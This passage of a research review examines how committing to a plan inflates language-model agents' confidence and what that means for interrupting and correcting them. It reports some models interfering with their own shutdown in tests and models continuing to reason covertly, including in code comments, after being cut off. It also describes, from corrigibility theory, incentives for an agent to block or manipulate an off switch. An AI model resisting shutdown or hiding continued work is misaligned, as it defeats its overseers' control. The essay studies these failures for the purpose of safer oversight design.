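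*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reused these scenarios with GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. They report results for the 30 biases mainly as a group and do not measure escalation separately. They say that models in the earlier study recommended continuing failing projects when someone mentioned sunk costs. This is misleading because the escalation test varied who had made the decision, not how much anyone had spent.

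They also tested a simple remedy, telling the models to think carefully and to decide only on objective facts and expected outcomes. Across the 30 biases, the share of answers that matched the models' answers to the unbiased versions fell by 4.4 percentage points. Escalation was not among the five biases that improved most or the five that worsened most. An engineer therefore shouldn't rely on telling a model in general terms to be objective.

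Huang and colleagues also tried changing the open models' internal activity directly. They found a pattern that distinguished prompts encouraging a bias from prompts discouraging it, then subtracted that pattern as the model answered. This reduced biased answers by about 28% in this group, but it cut Qwen's performance on other tasks by 19 points. Subtracting random patterns worked almost as well, so general disruption of the model may account for much of the improvement.

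### Early answers in longer conversations

The investment tests involve one or two decisions, whereas an agent may build on an early decision for hours. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) comes closer to that situation by testing longer conversations. It gave 15 models the same tasks either in one complete message or in pieces spread over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions arrived in pieces.

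The models often guessed the missing details, wrote a full answer too early and kept relying on it after later messages showed the guesses were wrong. When the researchers put all the pieces of the instructions into a single message, the models did almost as well as with the original instructions, so the wording of the pieces was not the main problem.

Another version repeated all the earlier instructions in a final message, so the models had everything they needed in one place. This recovered only some of the lost performance. The models' earlier answers were still in the context, and commitment to them could explain the remaining loss. But those answers also contained wrong assumptions that could have misled even a model that hadn't written them. The study didn't test the same answers credited to someone else, so it can't separate the two explanations.

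For example, an engineer might mention an hour into the migration that European customers' records have to stay on a separate server. The coding agent could add a special case to the script it has already written, even though the new requirement calls for a different design. It would be responding to the instruction but still keeping its original plan.

Getting a model to drop a failing plan doesn't guarantee that its next plan will be better. In the picture-puzzle experiment, removing the two Qwen models' earlier reasoning did much more to make them drop wrong solutions than to help them find right ones.

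### Failing to notice and refusing to switch

An agent can stay with a failing plan because it hasn't noticed the failure, or because it has noticed and continues anyway. Let $n$ be the chance that it notices and $s$ the chance that it switches once it has. If it never switches without noticing, then

$$P(\text{continue} \mid \text{plan is failing}) = (1-n) + n(1-s)$$

Two coding agents could each continue with 60% of failing migrations for different reasons. One might detect only 40% of the failures but always switch plans when it does, while the other detects every failure but switches only 40% of the time. Automatic checks that count the records in both databases would help the first agent a great deal but hardly help the second, which already detects every failure.

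Barkett and colleagues and Malberg and colleagues wrote the bad results into their prompts, so the models had little chance to overlook them. Their experiments mainly test whether a model switches plans once it knows the current one is failing. o4-mini did well in the version based on Staw's design, which shows that it can cut its losses when it knows about them, but it may still miss losses that it has to discover for itself.

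The household agent in *EmbodiedMonitor* that mistook dropped bread for eaten bread thought its plan was working, so it wasn't refusing to change a plan it knew was failing.

Some agents notice a problem but can't work out what to do about it, as GPT-5-mini's results on the *DERELAB* puzzles showed. An agent in that position might continue with its original plan because it has no better one, and more evidence that the plan is failing wouldn't help.

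Reluctance to switch also seems to depend on the task. In Li and colleagues' study, agents changed direction often in web searches but less often in command-line tasks, where switching takes more work and continuing is sometimes the right decision.

Repeating a failed step can be reasonable too. Suppose a database command fails, and the fault is equally likely to be temporary or permanent. If it is temporary, each attempt has a 50% chance of success. If it is permanent, no attempt will succeed. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the next attempt works is

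$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{0.5^k}{0.5^k + 1}$$

after $k$ failures. This is about 17% after one failure, 10% after two and 6% after three. One retry may be worthwhile if it takes a few seconds, but an agent that tries the same command twenty times is ignoring what the failures show.

An agent may also repeat a failed step because a summary of its history left out the result of the first attempt. The agent no longer has the evidence that the step failed, so its behavior looks like stubbornness when the cause is missing information.

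To tell these cases apart, an experimenter could copy the agent just after a trial of plan A has failed. The experimenter would ask some copies what the trial showed and how likely the plan is to work, and let the others carry on with the task. If the first group misses the failure, the problem is that the agent doesn't notice it. If the first group describes the failure correctly but the second group continues with plan A, the experimenter still has to check whether finishing plan A is worth more than starting plan B.

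An agent may continue a failing plan without justification for reasons other than having committed to it. We would have good evidence that commitment made the plan harder to abandon only if the plan was chosen at random and the agent still continued more often when the work so far was its own than when it was a colleague's.

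## What could cause the effect, and is it irrational?

At least four things could explain a rise in confidence after a commitment. One of them could make the rise rational, because a past choice can be evidence. For example, some extra confidence may be justified for an agent whose earlier reasoning has dropped out of its context. In the latitude quiz, however, Gemma's extra confidence was mostly a mistake, whatever caused it.

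### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that language models predict text, and text that favours a plan makes further praise of that plan more likely. If this is the cause, the model's confidence should rise just as much when a colleague wrote the earlier text as when the model wrote it.

A model could also treat its own choice as evidence. A coding agent that sees it picked plan A might infer that it had good reasons, much as Bem thought people do. The rise in confidence should then depend on how much evidence the choice gives about the plan. It should disappear if the agent learns that the plan was picked by a coin toss, and an equally reliable colleague's choice should raise the agent's confidence at least as much as its own.

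Another possible cause is training that rewards coherence, perhaps because people who rate a chatbot's replies dislike contradictions. Khullar and colleagues suggest that as training makes models behave like coherent agents, this coherence can distort their evaluations. A habit of staying coherent would apply to anything in the model's own turn, even an answer picked by a coin toss, and should be weaker in the same model before chat training.

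The last explanation concerns only stated confidence. When an agent reports 85%, the number may partly reflect how ready it is to act on its plan. Choosing the plan could then raise the number without changing the agent's estimate of how likely the plan is to work. In that case, the rise should predict what the agent does next but not whether the plan succeeds.

The table shows how two experiments would separate the first three explanations. Testing the last one requires comparing stated confidence with token-probability confidence.

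| Explanation | An equally reliable colleague gave the answer | The answer is in the model's turn, but a coin toss picked it |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | Same rise | Same rise |
| Inference from the choice | Same rise or larger | No rise |
| Training for coherence | Little or no rise | Same rise |

Several causes may operate together. The text prediction explanation can be tested only in its narrow version, in which it makes no difference who wrote the earlier text. No experiment could refute the broad version, because everything a model writes is a continuation of its context.

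There is little evidence on whether training causes the effect. Tsui's fine-tuning experiment shows that different training examples can make a model much more likely to correct errors in its own turn. But Armstrong found that after instruction tuning, a planted answer often pushed later answers in the opposite direction, which we wouldn't expect if training generally pushed models towards coherence.

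### Treating a choice as evidence

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, worked out the inference explanation for people. They start with two observers of the same faint stimulus, such as dots drifting left or right. One says which way the dots are moving, and the other judges how likely that answer is to be right. The judge has her own imperfect view of the dots, and she should combine it with the answer she hears:

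$$P(d \mid X, a) \propto P(d \mid X)\; P(a \mid X, d)$$

Here $d$ is the true direction, $X$ is what the judge saw and $a$ is the other observer's answer. The first term is what the judge's own view suggests. The second is the probability that the other observer would give that answer if the dots were moving in direction $d$. A reliable observer says "left" more often when the dots are moving left, so hearing "left" should make the judge more confident that they are.

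Fleming and Daw propose that people use their own actions as evidence when they judge their decisions. The evidence behind a decision and the evidence used to judge it may be partly separate in the brain, so an action can reveal evidence that the person can't inspect directly. This also explains how people notice a mistake just after making it, since confidence in a two-way choice could never fall below 50% if the same evidence drove both the choice and the judgement.

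The answer adds no information if the judge already has all the evidence it was based on. The second term is then the same for both directions and cancels out. The theory therefore doesn't imply that people should always become more confident in what they chose.

Kumaran and colleagues cite this theory and suggest that Gemma's visible answers served as a proxy for the evidence that had produced them. They also attribute the effect to a drive for self-consistency. These explanations differ because a drive for consistency could make a model defend an answer that carried no evidence.

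### When a past answer is worth something

Suppose a model gives option b a probability of 0.75 and option a a probability of 0.25, then picks its answer at random according to those probabilities. It picks b. The chance of picking b was 0.75 whether or not b is correct, so Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.75}{0.75 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.75$$

If the model can work out the same probabilities again, seeing its answer should not change its confidence. For example, if it rated b more likely than a but happened to pick a, it should still think b is more likely.

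The latitude quiz was close to this case. Gemma answered without written reasoning, and the question was still in its context in the second turn. The second prompt may have changed Gemma's probabilities slightly, so the first answer could have carried a little information.

That information could justify only a limited rise in confidence. Gemma's first answers were right about 76% of the time, so its average confidence in them should also be about 76%, whatever it infers from seeing them. On a separate set of questions, Kumaran and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.09 in its initial confidence. If the error was similar in the quiz, the initial average was at most 0.09 too low. When there was no advice, seeing the answer raised average confidence by 0.21. So at least 0.12 of that rise was unjustified, assuming the token probabilities measured belief and not just a tendency to repeat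 the answer.

Now suppose the coding agent spends an hour checking whether anyone still uses an old table and concludes that nobody does. A summary of its history keeps the conclusion but drops the searches. Judging only by the other evidence in its context, the agent would give a 55% chance that the table is unused. If its conclusions after such searches are right 85% of the time, its confidence should be

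$$\frac{0.55 \times 0.85}{0.55 \times 0.85 + 0.45 \times 0.15} \approx 0.87$$

The rise from 55% to 87% is rational here. An engineer who hid the earlier conclusion to avoid bias would discard an hour of useful work.

The calculation assumes that the remaining evidence is independent of the lost searches. If the 55% already reflects some of what the searches found, 87% is too high. The 85% should also come from the agent's record on similar tasks, because an overconfident agent would overestimate its own reliability. The agent must also count the conclusion only once. If it rereads the summary and treats the conclusion as fresh evidence, its confidence rises to over 97% without any new evidence.

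In the migration example, the agent's reasons for preferring plan A are still in its context when the engineer asks again. Its choice therefore adds little or no new evidence. To justify the rise from 62% to 85%, the choice would have to be as informative as independent advice from someone who is right about 78% of the time.

Staying consistent with an earlier choice can be useful even when it isn't evidence that the choice was right. Kumaran and colleagues describe an experiment in which people made a two-way judgement about the direction of moving dots and then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates leaned towards their first judgement. One explanation is that people stop tracking the other possibilities once they have decided, which saves effort and simplifies planning. A coding agent might benefit from treating plan A as settled for the same reason, but that benefit doesn't justify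 telling an engineer that the plan has an 85% chance of working.

### Stated confidence and readiness to commit

In the June 2026 study, Kumaran tested whether a model's stated confidence tracks the correctness of its answer or its readiness to stand by that answer. The design comes from experiments in which rodents choose a side and then either wait for a reward or give up and start another trial.

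A model first answered a question. In a separate call, it saw the question again with its answer and rated its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Some models also gave a number from 0 to 100. In another call, the model chose between giving the answer to a fictitious user and saying "I don't know". The earlier prompts didn't mention this decision, so the model couldn't adjust its confidence rating to prepare for it.

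Kumaran tested four models without extended reasoning on two sets of multiple-choice questions, and four reasoning models on four sets, including very hard questions with free-form answers. The main measure compares two AUROC scores:

$$\text{gap} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{decision}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

One score measures how well confidence separates the answers a model gave to the user from those it withheld, and the other measures how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. A positive gap (the first score minus the second) means that confidence is a better predictor of whether the model gave an answer than of whether the answer was right.

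The average gap for stated confidence was 0.16 across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format. The gap was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations with reasoning models. The average gap for token-probability confidence was indistinguishable from zero. The results were similar when Kumaran removed a prompt warning to be careful and withhold doubtful answers.

A positive gap doesn't prove that stated confidence measures readiness to commit. Suppose a model honestly reports its estimate of the chance that each answer is right, and gives the answer whenever that estimate is at least 70%. Its stated confidence would predict its decisions perfectly, even if its estimates were poor.

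Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token-probability confidence could predict, then tested what was left. Reversing the procedure showed what token-probability confidence contained that stated confidence did not. The table gives typical AUROC scores for the models without extended reasoning. A score of 0.5 is chance.

| What is left of | Predicting the decision | Predicting correctness |
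|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | About 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Token-probability confidence | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The remaining part of stated confidence still predicted whether a model would stand by its answer, but no longer predicted whether the answer was right. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a component tied to commitment as well as an estimate of correctness.

Honest mistakes could also produce this pattern. If a model misremembers a date and overestimates its chance of being right, it will state high confidence and give the user the wrong date. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remaining noise would predict neither the decision nor correctness. But the noise would predict the decision if the model used that same estimate to decide. The results show that something unrelated to correctness affects both the confidence rating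 and the decision, but not whether it is readiness to commit or a mistaken belief about the answer.

The study also can't show that committing raises stated confidence, because the models always gave their ratings after answering. It makes this explanation plausible for rises in stated confidence, but doesn't explain the rise in the latitude quiz, which appeared in token probabilities. Testing the explanation directly would require assigning answers at random and measuring both stated confidence and token probabilities before and after the model sees which answer it supposedly chose.

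Kumaran suggests that the link might come from training, which may reward confidence signals that help a model regulate its caution and style, without requiring those signals to match correctness. The study didn't test this.

### Evidence from inside the models

Kumaran also looked for signs of Gemma 4 31B's later decision about whether to withhold its answer in the model's internal activity. Simple classifiers used the activity at the token just after the answer, before the prompt asking the model to decide. They predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66. The activity also fell into two distinct groups. The smaller group contained 15.7% of the cases, close to the 15.3% in which Gemma later withheld its answer.

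The classifier for the decision reached only 0.68 at the end of the question, before the list of options and the answer, and 0.94 after the answer. Kumaran takes this increase as evidence that readiness to commit emerges largely after the model has answered. Some or all of the increase could instead come from reading the options, so the experiment needs another measurement between the options and the answer.

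These internal signals affect behaviour. Kumaran found an activity pattern specific to stated confidence and added it to Gemma's activity while the model decided whether to answer. Pushing the activity towards low confidence made Gemma withhold more answers, while pushing it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma already withheld few. A pattern specific to token-probability confidence also changed its decisions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that boosting confidence signals made models withhold fewer answers and suppressing them had the opposite effect.

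A model's stated confidence seems to form before anyone asks for it. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B, using trivia questions. They found that the model evaluates its answer as soon as the answer ends, stores the result at the next token and retrieves it when asked how confident it is.

To test this, researchers copied the activity at that token from a question the model was unsure about to one it was sure about. The model's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Blocking its attention to the question and answer while it reported its confidence had barely more effect than a control. The stored activity also explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 10% for a set of measures based on token probabilities.

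If agents work in the same way, the coding agent may partly retrieve an old evaluation when asked for its confidence a second time. That could help explain why confidence fails to fall after bad news, but not why it would rise without any news. The experiments used short answers, so they don't show how an agent evaluates a plan that develops over several hours.

In the same study, the researchers supplied the model's earlier answer as part of the prompt. They point out that this produces the same internal activity as generating the answer, because the computation depends only on the preceding tokens. So the model will treat a forged transcript the same way as a real one if the two match exactly, including the turn markers.

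A model can therefore identify text as its own only from something in the context, such as the turn markers, a statement about authorship or the style of the text. Style may explain why Khullar and colleagues found that models were more lenient towards patches they had actually written than towards another model's patches in the same position. But style alone isn't enough, because models judged their own patches accurately in a new conversation.

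### Does it matter who the prompt says wrote the answer?

Two findings about authorship seem to conflict. When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that another model had given the first answer, seeing that answer no longer made Gemma stick to it. But Khullar and colleagues found that statements about who had written a patch barely changed the ratings the patch received.

The prompts put the text in different places. In the main latitude quiz, the first answer was in the model's own turn. For the version that credits another model, the preprint includes only the new user message, which refers to the answer "above", so the answer seems to have stayed in Gemma's turn. Khullar and colleagues varied the statements about authorship only when the patch was in the user's turn.

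| Where the text was | Prompt credits the model itself | Prompt credits another model |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own turn (latitude quiz) | Strong tendency to keep the answer | No such tendency |
| User's turn (code patches) | Strict rating | Similar strict rating |

Both results make sense if a statement about authorship can cancel the effect of the turn markers but can't produce that effect without them. GPT-4o may be an exception, given how strongly it responded to such statements in Wang and Koch's experiment.

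The tasks could also explain the difference. A patch contains code that the model can inspect, whereas a single letter gives it no reason to prefer one latitude. A statement about the author may matter more when the model has little other evidence.

If the latitude result is right, it counts against the narrow text-prediction explanation, because the effect disappeared while the same letter apparently stayed in the same place. The result is also hard to explain as rational inference. Gemma could roughly recompute its own probabilities but not another model's, so the other model's answer should have been more informative. If that model were right 76% of the time, seeing that it had also chosen b should raise a confidence of 0.75 to about 0.90. But Gemma was influenced only by its own answer, as training for coherence would predict.

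However, Gemma may have ignored the other model's answer only because the prompt listed that model's accuracy as unknown. To settle this, researchers would need to test all four combinations of turn and author on the same questions, stating the same accuracy each time. If they also tested a version where a coin toss picked the answer in Gemma's turn, they could tell whether Gemma was drawing an inference or just staying consistent.

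## What does it mean for interrupting and correcting agents?

Inflated confidence makes an agent harder to persuade, but it doesn't directly prevent anyone from stopping the agent or giving it new instructions. It may do more harm before anyone tries to intervene, because an agent that is too sure of its plan has less reason to ask anyone about it.

Suppose the coding agent is halfway through plan A. The engineer may want it to stop, to accept a new instruction, or to revise its belief that the plan is good. An agent can do any one of these without the others. It can stop at once but still give plan A an 85% chance of success, and resume it when restarted. It can switch to plan B on the engineer's orders while still believing plan A was better. It can also conclude that plan A will probably fail, but not stop a script that is still moving records. Post-commitment confidence inflation directly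 affects only the agent's belief, so testing whether an agent stops on command reveals little about the inflation.

### Stopping an agent

An agent is interruptible if people can stop or pause it without the agent working against them. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies this property in agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. In its example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. The average reward for the outdoor job is therefore 0.5, ignoring the time it takes to go out. As a result, the robot may learn to stay indoors, even though its owners consider the outdoor job more important.

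A safely interruptible agent still learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Whether an agent does so depends on how it learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the value of an action by adding its immediate reward to the value of what comes next:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

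Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the new situation and $\gamma$ is the weight on the future. Q-learning assumes the agent will take the best available next action, so a person forcing a different one makes no difference. Sarsa uses the action that actually came next, including a forced one, so interruptions distort its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong show that a simple change to Sarsa fixes this. Their proof also requires that pressing the button sometimes has no effect early in training, because an agent that people always interrupt can't explore enough to learn the task.

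This result is about what an agent learns from many interruptions. A coding agent's model normally doesn't change during a migration, so the engineer can't use the result to predict whether the agent will stop today. It matters more to a company that trains agents on tasks that people sometimes interrupt.

*Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) treats interruptibility as one part of corrigibility. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a corrigible agent as one that lets its programmers alter it or turn it off and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. Such an agent also repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it and any new agents it creates.

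Soares and colleagues show why this is hard to build into an agent that maximises a score. Suppose the agent expects a score of 10 for finishing its task. If shutting down when someone presses the button is worth only 4, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down is worth 15, the agent gains by getting someone to press it, perhaps by misbehaving. The agent is indifferent to whether the button is pressed only when the two values match, and none of the designs in the paper met all the researchers' requirements.

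They also argue that an agent won't become corrigible just because it is unsure of its goal. An agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might not know whether opiates or stimulants do this better. It will try to find out, but it will still resist anyone who wants to turn it off to stop the drugging, because it has no doubts about the rule it uses to define success. Similarly, the coding agent might be quite unsure whether plan A will copy every row, yet never question whether matching row counts prove that the migration worked.

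### The off-switch game

An agent that cares about the result has a reason to defer to someone who knows more. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) presents a simple model of this idea, in which a robot wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure how good its planned action is. The robot can act without giving the human a say, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

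Let $U$ be the value of the action to the human, and let switching off be worth 0. A human who always judges correctly allows the action only if $U$ is positive. Waiting is then worth at least as much as the better of the other two choices:

$$E[\max(U, 0)] \;\geq\; \max(E[U],\, 0)$$

This holds however confident the robot is, because the human will only stop it when stopping is right. Confidence affects the decision once asking has a downside or the human can make mistakes.

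Suppose a successful migration is worth 1, a failed one costs 2, and asking a fully informed engineer costs 0.1. The engineer approves the plan if it will work and otherwise stops it before it does any damage. If the agent's confidence is $p$, its two options are worth

$$\text{proceed: } p - 2(1-p) \qquad\qquad \text{ask: } p - 0.1$$

The agent should ask when the chance of failure times 2 exceeds 0.1, which is whenever its confidence is below 0.95. At 0.75, proceeding is worth 0.25 and asking is worth 0.65, so the agent asks. At 0.96, proceeding is worth 0.88 and asking is worth 0.86, so it proceeds.

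The difference between 0.75 and 0.96 is the average boost in confidence that Gemma got from seeing its own quiz answer. If the true chance of success is still 0.75, the company loses 0.40 from a boost of that size, the difference between 0.65 and 0.25. The agent hasn't resisted anyone in this case, and the engineer had no opportunity to object.

Mistakes by the human have a similar effect. Suppose there is no penalty for asking, but the engineer's verdict is right only 90% of the time and the agent has to follow it. At a confidence of 0.75, asking is worth about 0.63 and proceeding 0.25, so the agent asks. At 0.96, asking is worth 0.856 and proceeding 0.88, so it proceeds without asking. That can be the right decision if its confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. They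 conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

The model depends on the strong assumptions that the robot shares the human's interests, makes a single decision, and can learn about the value of its action only from the human's choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself. Their robot is also unsure of what the human wants, whereas the coding agent is mainly unsure whether its plan will work. The argument applies to the coding agent only if the engineer knows something about the plan that the agent doesn't.

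A trained language model may also obey a stop instruction because training made stopping its usual response, without calculating anything. In that case, a confidence of 0.96 wouldn't delay the stop. The engineer can also shut down the program that runs the agent. The game is therefore a better guide to whether an agent asks before acting than to whether it stops when told. Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests, so the means of stopping an agent shouldn't depend on its cooperation.

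### When instructions change during a task

Models often handle new instructions badly, but the experiments don't show that confidence in the old plan is the reason. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) gave open models altered maths and programming problems and inserted a correction partway through their reasoning. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late.

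In one programming problem, the correction changed the lowest score a jury could award from 0 to 1. A model noted the correction, reread the original problem and then expressed doubt about which version was right. The researchers call this self-doubt, although the doubt is about what the user said. Self-doubt accounted for about 80% of the errors when the correction came 30% of the way through the reasoning.

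The researchers then added a short note, written as the model's own thought, confirming that the correction came from the user. This solved the problem on two easier sets of maths questions and helped somewhat on competition maths and programming. On the easier questions, then, the models probably struggled mainly because they didn't trust the message, not because they were attached to their earlier reasoning. In the main version of the test, the correction appeared in the middle of the model's own reasoning, a strange place for a user's message, even though the system prompt had told the model to expect one. The researchers also didn't test models on unfinished reasoning credited to someone else, which would have helped isolate the effect of commitment.

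The same study shows that models can appear to stop reasoning when they haven't. When the researchers cut the reasoning short and demanded an answer, the models often continued reasoning inside the answer, which could make the answer ten times as long. In programming tasks, they sometimes reasoned in the code comments. An engineer who stops an agent should check that its scripts and helper processes have stopped too.

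These were single problems with no outside world to change. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real agent work by testing six models on 165 web tasks, such as finding a route or managing an online shop. The user interrupted 60% of the way through to add a requirement, correct a mistake or withdraw a condition. When the interruption corrected a mistake in the request, success rates ranged from 18% for Mistral Large 3 to 54% for Claude Opus 4.5. Without the correction, the models hardly ever succeeded. But the study had no comparison run in which the agent had the correct request from the start, so some of the failures may be due to task difficulty.

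In one task, the user changed the starting point while the agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university. In a failed run, the agent acknowledged the change but left the old starting point in the website's form, so its answer was for the wrong route. Similarly, after the coding agent hears that European records need a separate server, it might update its plan but leave a script running that sends every record to the old destination. The engineer should ask it to list the files, settings and running jobs that depend on the earlier instruction.

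Zou and colleagues also varied when the interruption came. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 47% of tasks when interrupted a fifth of the way through and 57% when interrupted four fifths of the way through. This suggests that agents don't always become harder to redirect as they do more work, although web forms are usually easy to change. The researchers report that smaller models did worse with later interruptions. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 have identical published results at three of the four interruption points, which suggests a copying error.

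An agent may also have to return to an earlier goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models run a simulated investment fund. In some runs, the prompt told the agent to make money until the fund reached a target, then return to its main goal of cutting emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The researchers measured how many of those stocks it failed to sell:

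$$\text{drift} = \text{final share after the profit phase} - \text{final share with no profit phase}$$

For example, if high-emission stocks made up 35% of the final portfolio after a profit phase and 5% without one, the drift would be 0.30. All four models drifted further after longer profit phases.

This looks like the effect of commitment, but a longer profit phase also fills the context with more examples of the same kind of trade, and Arike and colleagues found evidence that models copy such patterns more as the context grows. The models tested, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, are also old.

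### How often developers step in

Developers seldom stop a coding agent while it is working. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions with its agents, new users of Claude Code interrupted about 5% of its work steps and experienced users about 9%. Experienced users also approved all actions automatically in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, so they seem to let the agent run and step in when they see a problem. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while only 5% changed the requirements.

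Users correct agents much more often after a turn has finished than while it is running. In the Claude Code sessions that *SWE-chat* (2026) examined, users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns but pushed back after about 46% of their prompts. By then, the agent's decisions and code are already in the transcript, and models have tended to favour their own work in that situation.

The two sources seem to differ on how often the agent asks for help. According to The Decoder, Claude Code pauses to ask questions on complex tasks more often than people interrupt it. In *SWE-chat*, it asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. This may be partly because the sources counted different things. In Anthropic's data, only 13% of Claude's pauses were to clarify vague or incomplete requests, while 35% offered the user a choice between approaches. Neither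 source compares these pauses with the agent's confidence, so we don't know whether overconfident agents ask less often, as the off-switch game predicts.

### Giving way too easily

An agent that drops a sound plan at the first objection can do as much damage as a stubborn one. Suppose plan A is sound, but a reviewer wrongly objects to it at 10% of checkpoints. If the agent abandons the plan after any objection, the chance that the plan survives eight checkpoints is

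$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43$$

assuming that the reviewer's mistakes are independent. More checkpoints would make things worse for this agent.

Models can be swayed too easily. In the latitude quiz, Gemma often dropped an answer it couldn't see on advice that was no better than chance. Arike and colleagues also found that emails and news articles could pull agents away from their assigned goal without containing any instruction to change it. They scored this drift from 0 to 1, based on how much of its budget the agent failed to invest in line with its goal. When the goal was profit and the messages favoured lower emissions, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Scores were much lower when the prompt included a firm instruction to pursue only the assigned goal. Such an instruction might also make an agent slower to accept a legitimate change of plan, but the researchers didn't test this in these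 runs.

Following an order doesn't require an agent to change its beliefs. If the engineer tells the coding agent to switch to plan B, it should switch even if it gives plan A an 85% chance, and it should report that estimate. If the estimate fell to 40% merely because of the order, the engineer would lose a possible warning that the order was a mistake. But if the engineer gives a reason, such as "plan A failed on last week's copy", that reason is evidence, and the agent should lower its estimate by as much as Bayes' rule requires.

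The agent also has to identify who is giving the order. The note confirming that a correction came from the user worked well in the maths tests, but anyone could put the same words in an email or on a web page. The software that runs the agent should therefore mark messages from authorised people in a way that other text can't imitate.

### When to ask for confidence

Like an experimenter, the engineer can put the first question to a separate copy of the agent just before the agent picks a plan, then use the same wording at later checkpoints. The question should be about a specific result, such as the chance that every customer record will reach the new database unchanged.

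Before the agent commits to a plan, the engineer can also ask it what result would show that the plan is failing. The agent might answer that it would abandon plan A if a trial damaged more than one record in 10,000. Anyone can later compare the trial's result with that limit, whatever the agent then thinks of its plan. None of the experiments described here tested this method, but it avoids relying on a judgement that the agent makes after committing.

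If an agent's confidence rises between two checkpoints without new test results, the engineer should get another estimate before continuing. A model with a fresh context, told to look for ways the plan could fail, is a better source than the agent that has been carrying out the plan.

### Where to place checkpoints

The calculation from the off-switch game can also help to decide which steps need approval. Let $L$ be the loss if a step goes wrong, $q$ the share of failures that the reviewer would catch, and $c$ the cost of asking. If the reviewer never blocks a sound step, asking pays when

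$$(1-p)\,q\,L > c$$

Asking takes up a reviewer's time, including the time needed to get back to other work. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites recovery times of 10 to 15 minutes for developers fixing bugs and 30 to 60 minutes for those doing architecture or security work. The table is based on a recovery time of half an hour, a reviewer who catches every failure, and invented losses for four steps of the migration.

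| Step | Loss if it goes wrong | Ask if the chance of failure is above | Agent at 0.75 | Agent at 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a script in a spare folder | 0.5 hours | 100% | Proceeds | Proceeds |
| Run the script on a shared test copy | 4 hours | 12.5% | Asks | Proceeds |
| Send live traffic to the new database | 20 hours | 2.5% | Asks | Asks |
| Delete the old database | 500 hours | 0.1% | Asks | Asks |

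A rise in confidence from 0.75 to 0.96 changes the agent's decision only for the test copy. But the company shouldn't let the agent decide on the most damaging steps, because at 99.95% confidence it would delete the old database without asking. A rule that a person must approve every deletion works however confident the agent becomes.

How well the rule works depends on how closely the person reviews each request. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%. If a reviewer catches only half of all failures, asking is worth half as much, and each percentage in the table's third column doubles. Adding approval requests for trivial steps could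 reduce attention further. Anthropic advises policymakers against requiring approval for every action, arguing that this creates friction without necessarily improving safety.

A request should also show the reviewer exactly what will change. In the survey, developers who inspected diffs, which list changes line by line, were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings without close review. The survey can't establish that inspecting diffs caused this, since those developers may already have been more careful.

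The most useful early checkpoint is probably just after the agent proposes a plan. The developers' most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. An engineer can spot many of the first two problems in a written plan, before the agent has produced any work that could bias its judgement. Developers also wanted agents to check in before changing critical or production code (65%) and when instructions were ambiguous (57%).

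Later checkpoints should come at natural breaks, such as after the agent has moved one table and before it starts the next. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day field study, developers were most willing to accept an AI's suggestions right after finishing a piece of work, and often found them disruptive mid-task. The study was small, with 18 computers at the start and only 8 in active use by the fifth day. It covered suggestions about the developers' own code, not an agent's requests for approval.

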